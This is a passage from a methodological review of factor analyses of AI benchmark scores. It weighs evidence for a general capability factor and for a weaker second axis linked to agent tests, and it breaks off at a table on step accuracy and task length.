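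*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) builds on a much larger 2024 analysis by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which covered 591 models and 12 tests. One general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in test scores, and a narrower factor linked tests of knowledge with tests of reading and writing. Models with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, scored higher on both factors, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning learned knowledge and skill.

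### From one factor to eight

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks, 25 involving classification and 19 text generation. They tried three wordings of every prompt and averaged the results. They kept eight factors, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, precision, and graduate-level reasoning. Tasks that look alike sometimes fell under different factors. TriviaQA and GPQA are both question-answering tests, but TriviaQA fell under long-document comprehension and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, under graduate-level reasoning. Symbolic arithmetic shared a factor with a summarising task, apparently because both require exactness.

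*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. The factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading of at least 0.76 on it.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyzed 4,395 models, by far the most of these three studies. It used their scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, taken from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Correlations between tasks ranged from 0.11 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.64. Parallel analysis kept five factors, but the largest accounted for 72% of the variance that the five explained together, and the next for 16%.

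Creativity tests show a similar pattern. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) combined 67 sets of creative tasks into scores for six domains, such as humour, storytelling and science. Across 83 models, one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. This factor correlated with general knowledge and reasoning but was separable from both. On five tasks that people also took, creativity was significantly more general across tasks in models than in people.

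| Study | Models | Scores per model | Rule for keeping factors | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | eigenvalue above 1, and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | parallel analysis | 5 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | parallel analysis | 1 |
| Beaty and colleagues | 83 | 6 | parallel analysis | 1 |

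### Why the counts differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the analysts' choices, starting with the rule for keeping factors. Maimon and colleagues used an old rule of thumb, keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1, and aimed to explain 85% of the variance. This rule is generous for a table of 60 models and 44 tasks. In a table of random numbers that size, about 18 of the 44 eigenvalues would be above 1, and the largest would be above 3. A real table with a strong first factor has less variance left over for noise, so most of the eight factors could still be real, and Maimon and colleagues found the structure stable when they varied the tasks and models. But they don't claim that eight is the correct number, and parallel analysis would probably have kept fewer.

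Parallel analysis can also keep too many factors if many rows in a table aren't independent. With 4,395 independent models and 19 tasks, noise produces a largest eigenvalue of only about 1.1, so even a very slight pattern counts as a factor. But anyone can upload a model to the Open LLM Leaderboard. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard, points out that many entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, which it calls pseudo-replication. If the entries carried only as much information as 50 independent models, noise would produce a largest eigenvalue of about 2.4 instead of 1.1. A quirk of one popular base model could also show up in hundreds of rows and look like a separate ability.

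The mix of tests matters at least as much. A narrow factor can appear only if several tests in the battery depend on it. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because HELM includes four tests of how well a model predicts text or recognises grammatical sentences. Without those tests, they could not have found it. Haznitrama and colleagues' ten benchmarks include several hard tests of science, mathematics and programming, which developers all try to improve on at the same time.

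Haznitrama and colleagues also tested ten models on tasks adapted from psychological tests for people. In one task, models had to complete a grid of pictures. Scores on it had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average scores on standard benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open-weight model, solved 49% of these puzzles, while GPT-5 solved 28%. A battery with several tests like this one might well have had a second factor, but ten models are too few to be sure.

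Some analysts average groups of test scores before looking for factors, which makes a general factor look much stronger. Suppose 60 tests all correlate with each other at 0.5. The first component then explains 51% of the variance. If an analyst sorts the tests into six groups of ten and averages each group, most of the variation specific to single tests cancels out. The six averages correlate at 0.91, and the first component explains 92% of their variance, even though the models and their answers are the same. The 81.5% that Beaty and colleagues found for six domain averages is therefore not comparable with the 75% for ten separate benchmarks.

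Percentages can also be shares of different totals. In Kearns's data, the first principal component has an eigenvalue of 11.70, so it explains 62% of all the variance in the 19 tasks. The figure of 72% excludes variance specific to single tasks. Components include this task-specific variance, so Maimon and colleagues preferred factors, which they found more stable. Components and factors give similar percentages when tests correlate strongly. For example, Krakauer reports a first component that explains 90% of the variance in five tests. This implies an average correlation of about 0.875, so a single common factor would explain about 87.5% of the variance.

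Finally, analysts usually rotate their factors to make them easier to name, and this can completely hide a general factor. In the first section's example of two quizzes and two agent tests, all four tests loaded 0.74 on the first component, while the quizzes loaded 0.59 on the second and the agent tests loaded −0.59. An analyst can rotate these two axes by 45 degrees without losing any information. Each test then loads 0.94 on one axis and 0.11 on the other, and the result looks like two separate abilities. Maimon and colleagues assume that their factors are uncorrelated and favour rotations that leave each test with few large loadings, so a general factor was unlikely to appear among their eight.

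### How general and narrow factors coexist

Analysts don't have to choose between one general factor and several narrow ones. In a bifactor model, each score has three sources:

score = a × general factor + b × narrow factor + remainder

The general factor affects every test, each narrow factor affects only one group of tests, and the factors are uncorrelated with each other. For the quizzes and agent tests, the general factor accounts for 20% of each test's variance (a² = 0.2) and the narrow factor for 60% (b² = 0.6), leaving 20% that neither explains. Tests of different kinds share only the general factor, so they correlate at 0.2. Tests of the same kind share both factors, so they correlate at 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. If tests of different kinds correlated at 0.6, and tests of the same kind still at 0.8, the general factor would account for 60% of the variance and the narrow factor for 20%. An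 analyst could truthfully report a general factor and two narrower ones in both cases, but a second rating would be much more useful in the first.

In a hierarchical model, the general factor affects the narrow abilities, which in turn affect the scores. Burnell and colleagues didn't fit such a model, but their results are enough to derive one. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at 0.22. A general factor with loadings of about 1.0 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modelling reproduces all three correlations (0.51 × 0.43 is 0.22). So the study, though best known for finding three abilities, is also compatible with a general factor that would be almost the same as comprehension. All of these loadings are very uncertain because the study tested 29 language models.

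Hardy and colleagues compared six such structures using confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher assigns questions to factors beforehand and then checks how well that arrangement fits the data. They analysed models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks covering academic knowledge, science, mathematics, following instructions, and two kinds of reasoning. There were too many questions to fit at once, so they repeatedly drew samples of them and combined the results. They also used each structure to predict answers they had held back. The last column of the table shows how often a structure gave a correct answer a higher predicted chance of being correct than a wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

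| Structure | Misfit (RMSEA) | Prediction of held-back answers |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated narrow factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

A model with six unrelated factors fits the correlations worst, which is evidence against the idea that the benchmarks measure separate abilities. A single general factor does fairly well, and adding narrow factors to it (the bifactor model) improves both fit and prediction. The most flexible model fits best but predicts poorly, presumably because it also fits noise. Hardy and colleagues chose the bifactor model as the best compromise and concluded that the general factor is strong and stable across different samples of questions.

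Hardy and colleagues were much less confident about what the narrow factors mean. When they assigned questions to benchmarks at random and fitted the structures again, the flexible ones often still fitted well. So a good fit doesn't show that the narrow factors correspond to the skills the benchmarks are named after. Some questions also had more in common than any of the six structures could explain. They suspect this is partly due to quirks of the evaluation that are shared across benchmarks.

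### How much of the general factor is model size

Kearns argues that the general factor mostly reflects model size. Larger models tend to be better at everything, so scores from a mix of small and large models will correlate strongly even if nothing else connects the tests. To check this, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve for each task that predicted a model's score from its number of parameters, then correlated what the curves left unexplained. The mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations between a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, which is still 49% of the variance.

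Allowing for size removed about a quarter of the average correlation and left a fairly strong general pattern. Size also predicted only about 47% of the differences between models on the largest factor, so "proxy for size" is too strong a description of these results. But the number of parameters is a crude measure of how much went into a model. Two models of equal size can differ enormously in how much text they were trained on, and the curves don't adjust for that. A better measure of training effort might well lower the average correlation further, below 0.48.

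Kearns also built a model in which size influences several capabilities and these influence the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors held 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was illusory, but a version without size gave nearly the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Both versions transformed the scores to stretch out differences near the guessing level and near 100%, and this transformation, rather than the allowance for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The model also allowed the factors to correlate, and the three largest all rose with size, so some of the general pattern probably remains in their correlations.

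Hardy and colleagues also found that the general factor is closely tied to size on the same leaderboard, but they interpret this differently, treating the factor as a real feature of the models that size helps to predict. They estimated how each factor changes with size while allowing for who submitted a model and how it had been tuned. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 in the general factor, and this relationship was very consistent. The narrow factor for MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, rose by 0.52, and the other five barely changed (between −0.08 and 0.13).

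This second reading is more useful for judging whether abilities vary independently. If larger models are better at both science and programming, the two abilities rise together among real systems, whatever the reason. Controlling for size instead tests whether models that are better at science are also better at programming than other models of the same size. The mean correlation of 0.48 suggests that they usually are, though with many more exceptions than among models of all sizes.

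The narrow factors varied more with tuning than the general factor did. Models tuned to follow instructions scored 1.82 higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following test, 1.03 lower on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, and 0.22 lower on the general factor. Developers of these models therefore seem able to change a model's profile somewhat without changing its general level much, at least for following instructions. However, different people built the models being compared, so the tuning may not have caused the differences.

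### Whether the general factor is getting weaker

Krakauer asks whether the general factor changed as developers moved from building larger models to training models to reason at length. Of the 39 well-known models in the data, released from 2019 to 2025, only 22 had scores on all four main tests, which cover academic knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and short programming problems (HumanEval). Krakauer split these 22 into four periods and calculated the first principal component in each. The last column below gives the average share of variance that this component would explain if the four tests were unrelated, given the same number of models.

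| Period | Models | First component | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | about 70% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | about 50% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | about 50% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% | about 60% |

The headline result is the fall from 92% to 64%, which Krakauer attributes to specialisation. But the last group has only four models, and 64% is roughly what four unrelated tests would give. With so few models, the first component is bound to be large, because four points can differ in at most three independent directions, however many tests there are. Three points can differ in only two, so the 79% for the first group means even less. Krakauer acknowledges that the last group is too small for parallel analysis and calls its second factor suggestive. (The second eigenvalue of 1.88 reported for this group is also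 on an inflated scale. The eigenvalues of four tests should add up to 4, and on that scale it would be about 1.4.)

The two middle groups are a better comparison, and between them the share falls from 92% to 80%. On five tests, with seven models in each group, it falls from 92% to 77%. Parallel analysis confirms a general factor in both periods but doesn't support a second one. It is much less certain that the share really fell. The average correlation between tests dropped from 0.90 to 0.73, but with seven models the 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.73 runs from about zero to 0.96.

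Even a real fall in the correlations could have happened without models specialising. By 2024 the best models scored close to the maximum on some of these tests, which leaves less room for differences between models, so chance errors make up a larger part of the differences that remain. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.90 because they both measure one ability, and each also has some noise of its own. If the standard deviation of that ability among the models halves and the noise stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.69, which is close to the drop that Krakauer found.

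When Krakauer instead added the models one by one in order of release, the first component's share of the variance on the four tests stayed above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. This result is also inconclusive, because general improvement over the years keeps the correlations high. Adjusting for release date lowered the first component's share on five tests from 90% to 77%.

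Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between abilities by removing the first component and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24, and Krakauer takes this as a sign that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. But removing the first component produces negative correlations by itself. The five tests had nearly equal weights in that component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above its own level on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests, this forces the average correlation to about −1/4, almost exactly the mean that Krakauer found.

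The positive pairs are more informative because they go against this tendency. After the first component was removed, competition mathematics and hard science questions correlated at 0.59, and school mathematics and programming at 0.53. This fits the idea that one group of tests rewards long reasoning and another rewards carrying out a procedure. The correlation between competition mathematics and hard science questions was much weaker in mid-2024 (0.13) than in the preceding period (0.92), but with seven models in each period, that change could easily be due to chance.

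### What these batteries cannot test

Nearly all of these tests consist of questions with graded answers. Kearns's data are an extreme case, because the software gives the model a list of options and records the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. The model can't run out of time, lose track of its task or fail to respond, which are some of the main ways systems fail at long unaided work. The data Krakauer collected include SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair real software, but only 21% of the models had a score on it, and it isn't part of the four-test or five-test battery.

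Two of the ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed test agents. In Terminal-Bench, a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer, and in τ-Bench, it uses tools while dealing with a simulated customer. The loadings of these two benchmarks on the general factor were 0.83 and 0.82, in the same range as those of the question-and-answer tests. This is some evidence that the ability to work unaided rises with general competence.

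But the analysis had little chance of finding a separate factor for that capacity. The general factor explains about 68% of the variance in the two agent tests. Even if they shared all of the remaining 32% with each other and none of it with the other tests, a second component would have an eigenvalue of only about 0.6. Random data of the same size would give a second eigenvalue of about 1.3, so the usual form of parallel analysis would discard that component. A fair test of whether this kind of autonomy is separate needs considerably more agent tests. None of these studies measures a system's initiative or the independence it is granted.

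Even a very broad battery doesn't rate each model's generality, which depends on how the model's scores vary from task to task. An overall rating doesn't show that variation. In an example from Maimon and colleagues, two models had almost the same rating (1322 and 1316) on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, but clearly different strengths across the eight factors.

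Factor analysis also can't show weaknesses that all the models share, as with the Atari games that no technique could master. On the picture puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues used, the best of the ten models solved 49%, while people average 81%. After rescaling, the scores would show that this model was the strongest of the group, but not that it was far below the human average.

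## Factor analyses that include agent tests

Some factor analyses include at least four agent tests, whereas Haznitrama and colleagues had two, so they are more likely to detect the capacity for unaided work as a separate axis. They mostly find a dominant general factor, but there are also signs of a weak second axis with agent tests at one end.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and its single number

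Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines models' scores on dozens of tests, some of them agent tests, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Each model gets one capability number, C, and each test gets a difficulty, D, on the same scale. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

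where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and α is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A model one unit above it should score 73% if α is 1, and 95% if α is 3.

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. The formula can still compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI now also uses Bayesian modelling to show how uncertain each number is.

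The formula cannot represent autonomy as a separate dimension. Two models with the same capability number get the same predicted score on any given test, whether it is a quiz or a week of simulated office work. If one of them is unusually good at working alone, this appears only as prediction error. Ho and colleagues write that the one-number assumption "is of course not the case" and that they chose it for simplicity. The predictions still fit fairly well, explaining 81% of the variance on average on tests with more than 40 scores. But the models range from Claude 2 to GPT-5, and almost every ability improved over that range.

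The errors also differ by company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things.

This pattern continued in 2026. Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as expected for a model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have been better at software, and worse at mathematics, than their general index would suggest, although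 the mathematics gap may be narrowing. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 on the general index, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind it on the general index but three points ahead on software.

These gaps are small. The highest general index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, so the six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and software scores equals about five months of progress. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest general scores. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested, including these two, met Epoch's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work.

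### Epoch's second component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to benchmark scores. The first component explains about half the variance, and the listed weights, which make up 80% of the total, are all positive. Agent tests such as SWE-bench Verified (0.23) have weights not far below that of the science test GPQA Diamond (0.30).

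In parallel analysis, the second component is only slightly larger than would be expected from random data. These seven tests account for just over 80% of the sum of its squared weights.

| Test | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | operates a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | operates a desktop computer | 0.35 |
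| Factorio Learning Environment | builds factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | predicts simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | answers questions about videos | −0.35 |

All four tests at the positive end of the component are agent tests, and they carry 54% of the weight. The component looks like the autonomy axis that the earlier batteries could not show, but it also sorts models by developer. The five models that score highest on it are all from Anthropic, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI, which is why Epoch calls it "Claudiness".

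This component is constructed to be uncorrelated with general capability, so it describes a model's relative strengths rather than its overall level. A model with a low score on it can still be good at working alone. GPT-5 is at the OpenAI end and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at the Anthropic end, although GPT-5 is far more capable overall (2.65 against 1.81 on the original scale of Ho and colleagues). A regulator who used this component as an autonomy rating would probably rank the two models in the wrong order.

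The component doesn't weight all agent tests equally either. SWE-bench Verified and GSO-Bench, in which models speed up real software, are missing from the list above, so their weights must be fairly small. Some tests at the positive end require vision, because an agent that operates a desktop usually has to read the screen. But the two tests of understanding pictures and videos are at the opposite end, so the axis doesn't simply separate text from images.

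Missing scores may have distorted the second component. Epoch included models with at least eight scores and estimated the rest from the five most similar models, counting closer matches more heavily. The two published lists of weights together name 18 different tests, so a model with only eight scores had most of its scores estimated.

Filling the gaps with estimates from similar models could distort the result in two ways. The estimates follow the general pattern, which makes the first component look stronger. Also, if only a few models have taken two agent tests, the same few results supply most of both columns. If the two tests were unrelated and six models had taken both, a correlation of 0.4 or more in either direction would often arise by chance, and the estimates would spread it over the whole table. If most of those six models came from one developer, the effects of that developer's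 habits would spread too. Parallel analysis doesn't protect against this unless the random tables have the same gaps and the analyst fills them in the same way. The evidence for the second component may therefore be weaker than "borderline significant" suggests.

### A test with hypotheses fixed in advance

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses no estimated scores. The data come from a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis, a leaderboard whose operator runs every model with the same test software. Zhu kept 421 model configurations and 12 tests. A configuration is a model at one setting for how long it reasons, so some models appear more than once. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 tests.

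Zhu calls four of the tests economic benchmarks. In GDPval, judges compare pieces of professional work. In τ³-Banking, models carry out banking procedures that depend on a large set of documents. Terminal-Bench v2.1 and τ²-Bench are versions of the command-line and customer-service tests that Haznitrama and colleagues included. Zhu wrote down hypotheses and thresholds about an hour before capturing the data, but the plan became public only later.

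| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | more than 50% of shared variance | 74.5%, met |
| That factor follows release date | date explains at least 30% of it | 50.5%, met |
| Date adjustment weakens it | a fall of at least 15 points | 14.9 points, not met |
| After date adjustment, the economic tests form their own factor | parallel analysis keeps such a factor | not met |
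| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | interval excludes zero, and most of the four tests improve | met with linear methods |

The tests are very strongly correlated, with an average of 0.79. The first principal component explains 79.4% of the variance, with an eigenvalue of 9.53 out of 12. The second has an eigenvalue of 0.91, well below the parallel analysis threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor. Haznitrama and colleagues also found a single factor, but they used data from the same leaderboard, so the two results are not fully independent.

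Zhu adjusted for release date by fitting a straight line to each test's scores over time. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.8 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with release date. The shared trend alone would produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. After adjustment, the correlation falls to (0.8 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.61. The adjustment also removes real progress, since part of the rise in scores comes from developers learning to build better models. It is therefore most useful for comparing models released at about the same time.

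The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no fall or with one twice as large. Zhu had based the 15-point threshold on a misreading of Kearns's results, and kept it after finding the mistake. Using one row per model instead of one per configuration removes only seven rows from the table, but it raises the starting share to 90.2% and the fall to 24.1 points.

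These shares are unstable partly because of how Zhu calculated them. A single factor always holds 100% of the shared variance, so Zhu had to extract three factors to get a meaningful share. They hold 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32 units of variance. But the second principal component of the whole table has only 0.91 units, so the second factor's 2.34 units must include some of the general factor's variance. If neither of the smaller factors can hold more than about 0.91 units, the largest direction holds at least 83% of the shared variance. Zhu also notes that the fitting method determines the leading direction only weakly in this table. I would therefore put little weight on the 74.5% or its fall, and more on parallel analysis keeping one factor both before and after date adjustment.

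### What happens when three factors are forced

The economic tests do separate if Zhu keeps three factors after adjusting for date, but none of the rules fixed in advance supports keeping three. These are the loadings for the three-factor solution.

| Test | What it covers | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | command-line tasks | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| GDPval | professional work | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
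| Terminal-Bench Hard | harder command-line tasks | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AA-Omniscience | broad knowledge, with penalties for made-up answers | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| τ³-Banking | banking procedures | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| τ²-Bench | customer service with tools | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| AA-LCR | reasoning over long documents | 0.34 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | very hard academic questions | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
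| SciCode | scientific programming | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| CritPt | research-level physics | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| GPQA Diamond | hard science questions | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| IFBench | following instructions | −0.13 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

(The factors are correlated, so these loadings are weights and can exceed 1.)

Zhu's "economic" category is not the same as "autonomous". Terminal-Bench Hard is plainly an agent test, but Zhu classed it as scientific coding, although the original plan had put it with the economic tests. Moving it back to the economic group makes the separation clearer. The average absolute loading on the first factor is then 0.74 for the five economic or agent tests and 0.25 for the other seven, compared with 0.72 and 0.32 under Zhu's grouping.

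AA-Omniscience doesn't fit this interpretation. It is a knowledge test, but it loads more strongly on the first factor than τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking do. Models that are better at declining questions they can't answer correctly may also make fewer avoidable errors in long tasks. Or the factor may reflect something broader that recent training has improved, which includes long unaided work. GDPval is also an uncertain measure of autonomy, because its judges rate the quality of the finished work, not how long a model can work without help.

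Two of the correlations between the three factors are 0.67 and 0.72, so a model that scores high on one factor usually scores high on another. The loadings are also imprecise. The interval for τ²-Bench on the first factor runs from 0.10 to 0.78. The third factor consists almost entirely of CritPt, on which most models score close to zero, so it may mainly reflect the few models that could solve any of its problems.

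### Why several factors still predict better

Zhu then tried to predict each economic test from the other 11. A linear method explained 77.1% of the variance in the economic scores using only the average of the other tests, and 80.8% using three factors. The gain of 3.7 percentage points is small, but its 95% interval (1.9 to 5.5) excludes zero. Predictions clearly improved for three of the four economic tests, while the result for τ²-Bench was uncertain.

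Parallel analysis, applied correctly, can retain only one factor even when several would improve prediction. For example, a battery could have four agent tests and eight quizzes, with correlations of 0.82 between tests of the same kind and 0.76 between tests of different kinds. The average correlation would be 0.79, as in Zhu's data, and parallel analysis would discard the second factor because its eigenvalue is only 0.50. But a single average of the other 11 tests would explain 74% of the variance in one agent test, while separate averages for agent tests and quizzes would explain 78%. The gain in the share of variance explained is 0.037, the same as Zhu found.

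The second eigenvalue in this imaginary battery would pass 1.57 only if the correlation between agent tests and quizzes fell to about 0.55. With 96 rows, parallel analysis can therefore rule out a large separate ability but not a modest one.

The prediction result also has weaknesses. When Zhu used methods based on decision trees, the three factors did worse than the average on all four tests, by a much larger margin (0.23 for one method and 0.18 for the other). The linear result is probably the better guide, because the tree methods fitted the economic scores less well and 96 rows is little data for them. But the plan hadn't specified which method would count.

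Three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other tests, by 0.048 on average across the eight. So the information missing from the single average isn't specific to agent tests, and some of it may be unrelated to them. When predicting each of the four economic tests, Zhu kept the other three among the predictors. Withholding all four would show whether ordinary tests contain the missing information, but Zhu didn't do this.

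### How much agent tests differ among themselves

Even if agent tests measure something that quizzes miss, it needn't be a single ability. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) sorted 30 benchmarks, most of them agent tests, into five groups: programming, research and reasoning, office work, operating graphical interfaces, and calling software functions. It then combined the results to estimate each model's ability in each group. Across 55 models, the first component explained 54.8% of the variance, and it took three components to reach 80%.

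This looks like a much weaker general factor than the one in Zhu's data (79.4%), but the missing scores could explain much of the difference. Krsteski and colleagues included models with results in at least two of the five groups and filled each gap with the group average. Unlike Epoch's method, this weakens correlations. For example, if the true correlation between every pair of groups were 0.8 and half the scores in each group were missing at random, filling the gaps with averages would cut the correlations to 0.4 and the first component's share from 84% to 52%.

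Needing three components to explain 80% of the variance isn't evidence of three abilities either. If all five groups were equally correlated and the first component explained 54.8%, the other four would explain 11.3% each, and it would take four components to reach 80%. For single benchmarks, the first component explained only 25.0% to 33.5%, but the gaps in the data are worse there, because some benchmarks have results for just five models.

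Krsteski and colleagues also ranked models on a single ability scale, using the raw results without filling in missing ones. Among 74 models, this ranking correlated at 0.84 with Epoch's general index. The ranking and the index share some tests, and a few of the 30 benchmarks are ordinary mathematics or knowledge questions. Still, results that come mostly from agent tests put models in much the same order as Epoch's index.

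A cleaner comparison comes from AgentBench, which tests agents in several environments. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found that the first component explained 60% of the variance in five AgentBench scores, but from only 25 models. They also studied single tasks within benchmarks, using a measure they call effective dimensionality:

ED = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The λs are the eigenvalues. The result is 1 if one component has all the variance, and 10 if ten components share it equally. The first section's example of two quizzes and two agent tests has eigenvalues of 2.2, 1.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so the result is 16/6.88, or about 2.3.

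For 134 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the figure is 7.9. Sha and Zhao treat this as an upper limit because pass-or-fail results inflate it. Correcting for this lowers it to about 4. They report the first component's share of the variance as 34.4% in one place and 50.5% in another. Only the lower share is compatible with 7.9, since a share of 50.5% would limit the figure to 3.9.

The first component correlates almost perfectly (0.999) with the share of tasks an agent solves. The second separates agents from 2024 from later ones, which Sha and Zhao attribute to a change in how agents find their way around a codebase. The third separates open-weight models from those available only through a company's service. So a test consisting only of unaided software repair still has more than one dimension, but the smaller dimensions seem to reflect when and how people built the agents.

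Other agent tests are much more uniform. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard lists 20 categories, but one component explains 81% of the variance in its tasks. Grouping the tests on Zhu's leaderboard by their correlations put τ²-Bench on a separate branch from the other three economic tests. Agent tests have a similar format, but they don't necessarily measure the same thing.

### Four explanations for a second axis

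Chance could explain much of what these analyses found. Epoch's second component barely passes its threshold, and Zhu's fails. Scoring rules also add noise. In HarveyAI-Lab, a set of legal tasks in Messier, each task has between 23 and 194 checks, and an attempt succeeds only if it passes all of them. Agents passed about 29% of the checks but succeeded in only 0.17% of attempts. A test on which nearly every agent scores zero will correlate weakly with most others, whatever ability it requires. But chance doesn't explain why Claude models in most generations have done better at software than their general index predicts.

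Part of the axis may reflect differences in the software that connects models to tools. Krsteski and colleagues define an agent as a model together with this software, because changing the software can substantially change the model's results. They kept the best result for each model on each benchmark, which favours models that people have tried in many setups. Much of Epoch's data comes from outside sources that don't use the same software for every model. If a developer also builds good agent software, its models would then appear unusually good at agent work. Zhu's data are better in this respect because one operator ran every test the same way, and in those data the economic tests did not form their own factor.

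The developers' priorities fit Epoch's results best. They explain why the models sort by company and why mathematics is paired with video at the other end of the axis, which no theory of autonomy would predict. They also make the evidence weaker than the number of models suggests, because five Claude models with similar profiles are closer to one observation of Anthropic's choices than to five independent observations of how abilities combine. Epoch takes the component as a bit of evidence that developers have to work on different abilities separately.

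There is also some direct evidence of a real difference in ability. In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the scores of 15 model services on ordinary capability tests to predict how well each would carry out the separate operations in τ²-Bench tasks. The predictions were only partly right, and models with similar test profiles could differ substantially in execution. These differences stayed consistent across subsets of tasks, which would be unlikely if they were noise. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) likewise reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar scores on mathematics problems but differed significantly in the abilities that agents need for mathematical work, though it chose these models as examples.

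A real ability and a developer's priorities could both explain the second axis. Anthropic could have made its models relatively better at agent tests only if training for those tests doesn't raise every other score by the same amount. The second axis is probably real, much smaller than the general factor, and currently reflects who built a model as much as how long the model can work alone. An analyst could separate these two influences by giving every model the same agent software and tests, then checking whether the axis also appears among models from a single developer.

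## Predicting long unaided work from ordinary test scores

If the ability to work unaided is just intelligence applied for longer, a model's scores on ordinary tests should predict how long a task it can finish alone. The simplest version of this idea treats a long task as a chain of short ones.

### From single steps to long tasks

If a system gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length H at which the chance of success falls to s:

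H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% if the system repairs nine in ten errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 69 |
| 97% | 23 | 7 | 231 |
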